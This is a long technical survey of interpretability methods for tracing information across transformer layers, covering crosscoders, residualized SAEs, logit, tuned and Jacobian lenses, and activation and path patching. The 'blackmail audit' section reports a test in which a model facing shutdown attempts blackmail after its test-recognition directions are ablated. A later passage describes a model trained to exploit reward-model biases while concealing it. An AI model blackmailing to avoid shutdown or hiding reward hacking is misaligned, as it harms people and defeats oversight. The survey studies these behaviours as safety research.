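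A feature might point along (1, 0) at layer 1 and along (0, 1) at layer 2. If the activations are (3, 0) and (0, 3), an encoder that gives each layer half the weight computes a strength of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The decoder multiplies 3 by each layer's direction and recovers both activations. A dictionary whose features keep the same direction at every layer would need two features to recover them.

The training loss is

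$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert a^l - \hat a^{\,l} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\,l} \rVert$$

where $W_{dec,i}^{\,l}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $l$, whose length is not fixed. The penalty adds these lengths over the layers. A feature with lengths 3 and 4 at two layers costs $7\lambda$ per unit of strength, exactly as much as two separate SAE features would, so Lindsey and colleagues can compare the loss directly with that of ordinary SAEs. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, the cost would be $5\lambda$, and the loss would favour features that spread over several layers.

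The version above is acausal, because the strength of a feature at layer 1 can depend on activations at layer 18, which the model computes later. Other versions restrict which activations each feature can depend on.

| Variant | A feature reads | It reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

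The table's example of a strictly causal design is the cross-layer transcoder, which researchers use for circuit tracing. It cannot capture what attention layers compute.

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons for wanting shared features. One is that a feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and separate SAEs for each layer would find it again each time. In their example, features 1 and 2 are present from layer $L$ to layer $L+4$. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, which remains until layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 features. A causal graph of these would need ten arrows to show features persisting, plus two for each of the two layers that compute feature 3. An ideal crosscoder would find three features, and its graph would need only two arrows, from features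 1 and 2 to feature 3. The second graph is much easier to read, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causes it shows probably differ from what happens in the model.

Their other reason is cross-layer superposition, the joint computation of one feature by several layers that act almost in parallel. Ignoring attention, two layers compute

$$h_2 = h_0 + m_0(h_0) + m_1(h_0 + m_0)$$

The second MLP receives the output of the first, but it also receives $h_0$ directly. If the second MLP mostly responds to $h_0$, the two work in parallel, like one wide MLP. For example, if a feature with direction $d$ must reach strength 3, the first MLP might write $2d$ and the second $1d$. A dictionary for either MLP's output would find only part of the feature. This seems likely in a deep model, which often has more layers than a computation has steps.

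### Crosscoder features in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They describe their results as preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs, which indicates that the layers share a lot of structure. But each of its features needs encoder and decoder weights for all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 each. With large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* also argues that the separate weights for each layer limit efficiency. The weakly causal crosscoder needed slightly less compute than the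 acausal one for the same loss, but three to four times as many features.

To locate features, Lindsey and colleagues measured the length of each feature's decoder vector at every layer. Most features peaked at one layer and weakened on both sides of it. Some faded abruptly, but many faded gradually and remained substantial at most or even all layers. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature was strong. In one example, a feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

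In a related experiment, a crosscoder was trained to read the stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Features in the shared group often had rather different directions in the two places. MLPs therefore seem to pass on many features with the same meaning but a new direction. This could cause the drift, and would also explain why following a fixed direction loses these features.

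Many features grow gradually across layers, as one would expect from cross-layer superposition, but this growth doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. Suppose a feature has strength 1 after the first layer, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Each layer may have computed a third of it from the original input. Or the first layer may have computed it alone, and each of the next two detected it in the stream and added one unit. Ablating the first layer's contribution would leave a strength of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Lindsey and colleagues mention this kind of amplification and conclude that telling the cases apart would take circuit analysis.

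The results of Lawson and colleagues suggest another explanation. A crosscoder feature has one strength per token, and the ratio of its lengths at different layers is the same for every token. If a feature appears abruptly at layer 3 on some tokens and at layer 5 on others, the best compromise is a medium length at layers 3 and 4 and the full length from layer 5 on. This would look like gradual growth even though the feature did not grow gradually on any token.

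Sharing features across layers also hides differences that may matter. Lawson and colleagues first tried a crosscoder-like design but dropped it because it gave each feature a single strength for all layers, so they could not plot how the feature's activity changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that layers should share a description, since early layers mainly encode the token itself and later layers mainly encode its context.

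### Training dictionaries to fit together

Later methods keep a separate code for each layer but train the dictionaries to fit together. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) argue that separately trained SAEs make circuits look more complicated than they are. One layer's SAE may have a feature for plural nouns, while the next layer's SAE splits it into several narrower features or leaves it out. The earlier feature then appears to affect many later ones, although the model may have passed on only one piece of information.

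The SCALAR benchmark ranks the links between two SAEs by importance, keeps only the top ones and measures how far the model's output moves from the original. It repeats this for different numbers of links and takes the area under the resulting curve as the score, so a low score means a few links are enough to keep the output close to the original. A relative version divides this score by the number of possible links.

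They used it to test Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all features of the earlier dictionaries plus a block of new ones. In a toy model with four layers and 216,000 parameters, Staircase SAEs improved the relative score by 63% across whole transformer layers but made the absolute score 29% worse. At the last layer, the relative score was 89% better and the absolute score 126% worse. The dictionaries there are four and five times the normal width, so they allow 20 times as many possible links, which explains the whole difference between the two results. Someone reading a circuit has to deal with the actual links, so the absolute score seems more useful here. The absolute score improved by 19% when the SAEs were on either side of just an MLP rather than a whole layer. On GPT-2 small, Fillingham and colleagues report a relative improvement of 38.7%.

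Instead of sharing features between layers, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove what the layers have in common. They fit a linear map, plus a constant, from an earlier layer's activation to a later one's and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r^{\,l'} = h^{\,l'} - (A\,h^{\,l} + c)$$

To reconstruct the later activation, residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) add the prediction back in. On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, they recovered less of the variation in the activations than ordinary SAEs did (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%), but their features overlapped less. They also preserved the model's predictions better. On Gemma 2 9B, replacing several layers with ReSAE reconstructions in one pass raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. On Pythia, however, ordinary SAEs did better in this test when few features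 could be active at once. ReSAEs may have done better partly because their reconstruction of a later layer also draws on the features active at earlier ones.

ReSAEs were usually worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the rest, so Poduval and colleagues don't recommend them for every purpose. What remains after the subtraction also doesn't exactly match what a layer has newly computed, because the method counts anything linearly predictable from the earlier activation as carried forward, even if the layer computed it anew.

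Sparse-to-sparse learning creates connections between features at different layers during training. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict which features will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. They start at the last layer, where the features have to preserve the model's output, and work back to the first. At each earlier layer, the decoder predicts the next layer's activation, and the next layer's encoder converts this prediction into feature strengths. Training brings these strengths closer to those the encoder computes from the real activation.

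To evaluate the result, they used the matrix $M$ from above to compute how much of each feature's total link weight falls on its five strongest links. In GPT-2 Large, the share was 55% for the new method, 37% for crosscoders and 23% for ordinary SAEs. The new method had the highest share on all eight models tested. One feature, for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. Another, for speech, split into one feature for what someone said and one for who said it.

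Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with what the training rewards, and they rely more on steering and ablation. When they steered sentiment and truthfulness, keeping the overall change in the output equal across methods, their features had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. The margins were often small. On GPT-2 small, for example, their features shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.167, compared with 0.155 for the next best method. This is evidence that the features are useful, but training for predictability could still favour features whose successors in later layers are easy to predict over the ones the model uses.

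### Correlation and cause

Two features that are active on the same tokens at neighbouring layers may have no effect on each other. Both could respond to the word "panic" because each layer detects it separately in the token's embedding, which is still in the residual stream. Balcells and colleagues find it more plausible that the earlier feature causes the later one. But when they ablated features in GPT-2 small, the size of the effect correlated only weakly with their similarity measure.

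Laptev and colleagues tested their matches in a similar way, by removing a feature's matched predecessor and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the best match switched the feature off much more often than removing a random one of the top five, so similarity of direction is evidence of a causal link. Predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence, but this follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Since $h_{l+1}$ is $h_l$ plus what the layer adds, removing a direction from $h_l$ also removes it from $h_{l+1}$ unless the layer writes it again. A successful test of this kind therefore shows that the feature persisted, but gives little evidence of how the model first computed it.

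When a feature had active predecessors in both the stream and the layer's own output, switching it off usually required removing all of them. Often it stayed on even then, so the matching must have missed other causes. Laptev and colleagues list several candidates, including other features, other layers and other tokens. The influence of other tokens affects every method in this section, because they all compare layers at the same token position. If attention brings in a feature from an earlier token, the feature will look new where it arrives, and finding its source requires following the attention heads back to that token.

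## What do readouts in words at every layer show?

The methods in the last section follow features from layer to layer, but researchers have to work out separately what each feature means. A lens avoids this step by turning the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of words. Applying a lens at every layer shows how the list changes during a forward pass.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

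In 2020, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which Datta and colleagues later used in their study of letter counting. Its formula is

$$\text{logit lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The calculation skips the remaining layers, which is possible because the vector has the same number of entries at every layer. Other researchers use it to measure how much the last layers refine a prediction.

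The logit lens gives wrong readouts when a concept's direction changes between layers. Suppose a model represents Mars along (1, 0) at a middle layer, and later layers change this to (0, 1), which is also the unembedding vector for the word "Mars". If the middle-layer activation is (3, 0), the logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0. If an unrelated token has the unembedding vector (1, 0), that token scores 3 and ranks first. Readouts from early layers are the least reliable because the most layers follow them, and any of these can change a concept's direction. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that the statistics of activations at two layers differ more the further apart the layers are. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens fails entirely.

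Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It gives each layer a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, which translate the activation before the final output step:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the readout is as close as possible to the model's actual prediction. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output from an early layer, which is different from showing what that layer contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward. The logit lens gave "Mars" before "red", but only in the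 upper layers, and it gave meaningless fragments below 58%. In the first third of the model, $A_l$ changed almost nothing, and nearly all the difference between the two lenses came from $b_l$, which is the same for every text.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison to test their own method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which they published in July 2026. It takes the translation from the model's later layers instead of fitting it to the model's predictions. If one changes the activation $h_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount, the change passes through the later layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much entry $i$ of the final vector changes per unit of change in entry $j$ of $h_{l,t}$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged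 this matrix over the starting position $t$, over all positions $t'$ from there on, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to a model's training data:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

The lens then uses this one matrix in place of all the later layers:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

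In the Mars example, $J_l$ maps the activation (3, 0) to (0, 3), so "Mars" gets a score of 3. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the activation unchanged. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer short of the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

They averaged over many contexts to separate a concept from its use in any one prompt. Suppose that, on a question about how many legs a spider has, adding one unit along the spider direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 and the score of "eight" by 0.9. In each of two other texts that mention the animal again later, it raises "spider" by 0.8 and leaves "eight" unchanged. In the Jacobian for the question alone, "eight" would rank first for this direction. Averaged over the three texts, "spider" ranks first, with an increase of 0.6 against 0.3 for "eight". The readout therefore lists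 words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

Including later positions in the average is important, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. In the quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens that covered only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda explains this with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although that word is very unlikely to come next there.

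Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known, unstated intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The J-lens still beat the other lenses when the researchers averaged over ten prompts instead of 1,000. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a small advantage for the J-lens on another model, Minerva-7B. In the middle layers, the J-lens identified 25 prompts on which the model seemed to represent something it left out of its answer, and the logit lens identified 21 of them. In the early layers, each lens found some prompts that the other missed, which the study attributes to noise.

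### What the readouts show over depth

Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5's readouts are mostly uninterpretable in about the first 38% of its layers. From there to about 92% of the way through, they contain concepts that are often neither in the text nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, they show the next token. For example, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the readouts went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven", and ended with "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

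Other measurements give similar boundaries. The top word in the readout almost never matches the model's next token in the early layers, matches slightly more often in the middle layers, and matches much more often in the final layers. The top word also tends to stay the same over several neighbouring tokens in the middle layers, but it changes from token to token in the early and final layers.

All these measurements use the J-lens, so the noise in the early layers may come from the lens itself. In those layers, a single averaged matrix has to approximate the effect of the most layers, so it may miss concepts that are present. An experiment that didn't use the lens gives some support for the boundary at layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the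 activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model does change at that depth, but the earlier layers may still contain concepts. Nanda and his students Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and also found bands of layers. These were less distinct, and the middle one seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

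Counting words across layers can overstate how much a readout contains at any one depth. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were among the top 25 words in the readout. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far reached the top 25 in at least one layer of the middle band, no matter how long the list had become. At any single layer, only one or two did. The figure of six therefore combines words from different depths, and no single state of the model need contain that many.

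When all the words in the list came from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts after the model had read only the first few. After eight animals, the readouts were mostly animal names, whether or not those animals were in the list. This looks more like a representation of the category "animals" than a memory of separate items. When the list switched to another category, most of the old words disappeared from the readouts within a few tokens.

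### Swapping a step in silent reasoning

The word "Mars" in a readout doesn't prove that the model uses Mars to reach its answer. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in the middle of a pass. Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, which is its row of the matrix $W_U J_l$. If the columns of $V$ are the directions of two tokens, the swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

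where $c$ is the pair of strengths along the two directions, $V^{\dagger}$ is the matrix that computes them from the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant", with everything else unchanged.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

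Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", and swapping the animals only swapped the answers indirectly, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

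Nanda accepts that conclusion, but his team's results on Qwen were less clear. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results don't show a separate intermediate step. He suspects the questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, the model could combine the two in parallel without first identifying France. The team reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typos, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities are plausible explanations. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes another unsuccessful attempt, on a much smaller and older model. More tests should be easy to run, because Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of models,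 offers the J-lens for twelve open models.

A successful swap may not show which part of the model computed the answer. A later layer may look up the number of legs from "ant", or it may pass on an answer that the swapped content already contained. To distinguish these cases, He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, used a small model whose modules can communicate only through a shared channel. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. For example, in one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers took the message sent by the module that stores who holds each object, copied it from the second input into the first, and asked where the football was. The receiving module should answer "room" if it ignores the message, "kitchen"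 if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory.

The answer was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97% of cases. But He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers, while the other looked them up. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both models.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues partly addresses this. They made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts, and replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent to match. A direction that carried only one finished answer couldn't have produced all three. However, across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. The swaps failed mostly when the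 original concept was weakly present in the readout.

### The blackmail audit

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for judgements that a model doesn't state. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's emails. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The readouts included "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. But readouts from early in the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

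To find out whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "testing", at every position in the middle band of layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation. With the ablation, the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. In most runs with the ablation, it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

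This shows that removing these directions can lead the model to attempt blackmail, which the unaltered model did not do in 180 runs. It is weaker evidence that silent recognition of the test had been keeping the model from blackmail. J-lens directions are by construction ones that make the model more likely to say certain words, so removing them also makes it less likely to write "this is a test" in its reasoning, and what it writes there influences what it does next. Nanda raises this objection and suspects that deleting the words from the model's output vocabulary would also have reduced stated recognition considerably.

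He still expects that some of the effect is real, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the 52 or so runs where it didn't mention a test. At the 7% rate found after ablation, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. These estimates are rough because the runs came from only six prompts and aren't fully independent.

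The lens also detected a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. They had taught it to exploit biases in the reward models that score its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readouts even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". The lens did not show these words for a comparison model, and the logit lens did not show them for the trained model. Nanda was impressed by this as a way of generating hypotheses, but he warns that such training can make a model represent its narrow training topic everywhere, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models.

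### What the readouts miss

A concept can appear in the readout without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving Spanish passages, then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks, but the swap changed the results of only some of them.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
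|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages partway | Yes | Yes |

The model can also use information that does not appear in the readouts. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, which requires an estimate of how many characters a line contains. Yet the readouts contained almost no numbers. When the researchers asked the model directly for the number of characters, numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping them changed the answer.

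Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero, but the model answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well as before. It also did much better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps. The roughly 25 J-lens directions active at a typical position account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. So a monitor using the J-lens could miss a harmful behaviour that has become routine for the model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model by itself.

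The lens is also limited because each direction belongs to a single token. A concept such as prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that a model reads, can appear only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". In Qwen, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found Chinese tokens for phrases like "what does it mean" in the readouts after ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, but the researchers haven't ruled out that the steering just damaged the model generally. Nanda suspects that models with a mostly English vocabulary have similar concepts, but no single tokens through which the lens could show them. The readout also doesn't show how its words are connected. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are separate entries, and the reader has to infer any relation between them.

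Using an averaged derivative has two more limits. A derivative describes the effect of only very small changes. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$ and $x$ is 1. A small increase in $x$ has no effect, so the derivative is zero, but increasing $x$ by 3 would raise the output to 2. Averaging can also hide a concept whose effect depends on the context. If a concept raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero.

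Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reach a similar conclusion by analysis, finding that the lens favours directions along which a small disturbance grows coherently. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, report that most of what the lens measures comes from a few concepts and from predictions only a short distance ahead. The lens may therefore give a low rank to a concept that matters only much later in the text. They propose a modified lens, which they say reads out intermediate concepts considerably better.

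### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the middle band as a counterpart of the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processes can read. They find several similarities. Few concepts are active at once, the same concept can serve many tasks, and in the middle band the next layer's MLP amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The abrupt switch between two countries also resembles ignition, the theory's term for a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace.

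The comparison is weakest on recurrence. In the brain, signals loop between distant regions, which can keep a thought active indefinitely and broadcast it back to the processes that supplied it. A standard transformer has no such loops within a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory, treat this difference as important in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits their model with inspiring much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache wrote after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore expert criticism, but not an independent test of the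 paper's results.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's successive layers might, over short periods, do what loops do in the brain, because a network without loops can reproduce a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. Over longer periods, the model has to pass its results through the text it writes. They don't claim that language models have the full architecture the theory describes, and they say they don't know whether the lack of recurrence matters for the theory's predictions about function. They also take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

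Ostrow and colleagues explain the earlier results without deciding whether there is a workspace, and Nanda says he isn't qualified to judge the analogy. Nanda and Wu argue that the theory is about how information is used, so finding a shared channel isn't enough to confirm it. The results on depth come from the readouts and swaps, which don't depend on the comparison to a workspace.

### Succession and cause

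When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 followed about eight layers later on the 0–100 scale, and 49 reached the top only at the end. The readouts alone don't show that the model computed 42 from 21 and 49 from 42, because $J_l$ links each layer to the final output, not to the next layer.

Suppose two models calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Model A adds 4 and 17 to get 21, doubles it to get 42, and then adds 7. Model B also computes 21 but never uses it. It gets 42 from a slower, separate computation, 4 × 2 + 17 × 2, and then adds 7. If each number appears in the readout at the same depth in both models, their readouts will look identical. We could tell the models apart by changing 21 to 22 when it first appears. Model A would then answer 51, while model B would still answer 49.

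A word that looks new may also have come from an earlier token through attention, as can happen with features matched across layers. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and he places the J-lens in the first group. But Gurnee and colleagues checked the arithmetic with activation patching, and the intermediate results had their effects at the depths where they appeared in the lens readout. Researchers still don't know what causes a concept to enter the readout.

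## How do interventions reveal the route that information takes?

Researchers change one part of a forward pass and measure the effect on the output to find out which component supplied a piece of information and which later component used it.

### Activation patching on a pair of prompts

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in the information of interest:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
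- Corrupted: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"

The clean prompt should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt mentions neither Mary nor John, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one of these names. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure has three runs, with made-up results:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The logit difference is 4.
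2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is 0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, with its saved clean value. The later layers compute as usual from the changed stream, and the logit difference is now 3.

The recovery score compares the three results:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{3 - 0}{4 - 0} = 75\%$$

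This one activation restores three quarters of the preference for "Mary". The scores of different heads don't have to add up to 100%, because several heads may carry the same information.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the model needs the activation. Suppose two heads both supply "Mary" and either is enough. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, patching one doesn't restore the answer in the corrupted run but does disrupt it in the clean run. The same head can therefore look important or unimportant depending on the direction of the patch.

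The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this choice largely defines the task under study. If the corrupted prompt replaced only "Mary" with "Anna", "John" would still appear twice. Any head that detects the repeated name would produce much the same output in both runs, so patching it would have almost no effect, even if the model relied on it.

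### Patching a single connection

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it, whereas path patching changes only what one component passes to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace a circuit in GPT-2 small, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a general method for stating and testing claims about which paths matter.

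Suppose head A in layer 3 writes something that head B in layer 7 and head C in layer 9 both read. To test only the connection from A to B, researchers run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations. They then rerun the clean prompt with A's output from the corrupted prompt, while holding all other heads at their clean outputs, and record the input that B receives. Finally, they run the clean prompt again, give B this recorded input, and let everything else compute normally. C still receives A's clean output, so any change in the logit difference comes from what A passes to B, either directly or through the MLPs between them.

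Attention head B has separate query, key and value inputs, and researchers can patch each one alone. This shows whether an earlier component A affects where B attends or what B copies.

### The route to "Mary" in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, completes sentences like the clean prompt above. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56.

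They worked backward from the output, starting with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looking for the heads that affect those, and so on. The table instead lists the main heads in order of depth. Layer numbers start at 0, and 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0) | Second "John" | First "John" | That the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
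| Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) | "went" | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | Second "John" | "went" | The same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
| Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Final "to" | "Mary" | The name "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) | Final "to" | "Mary" | The negative of "Mary" |

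The name "Mary" moves from its own position to the final "to" in one step. Information about John first reaches the second "John", by layer 6, and then the final "to", in layers 7 and 8. At that position, it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". These steps have to happen at increasing depth because each head can use only what lower layers have already written.

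Further patching showed that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the name to avoid, rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped places at the start. The new outputs carried the right name but the wrong position, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". When the outputs carried the right position but a random name, the difference fell only to 2.45.

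The full circuit has 26 heads, including some weaker ones. With all other heads set to their average outputs, it reached 87% of the model's logit difference. To check whether anything was missing, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. Most sets of heads passed, but a targeted search found sets for which the gap between the two logit differences reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLPs do, although the model can't do the task without those above the first layer.

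Knowing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict an error. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence in the middle that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

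### An effect at a layer does not locate the computation

Many studies patch the whole residual stream at one position, layer by layer, and report the first layer where this changes the output. That layer may be where the information reaches the patched position rather than where the model computes it. For example, suppose the model computes a fact at an early token in layer 5, and a head in layer 16 copies it to the last token. Patching the last token will then have no effect below layer 16.

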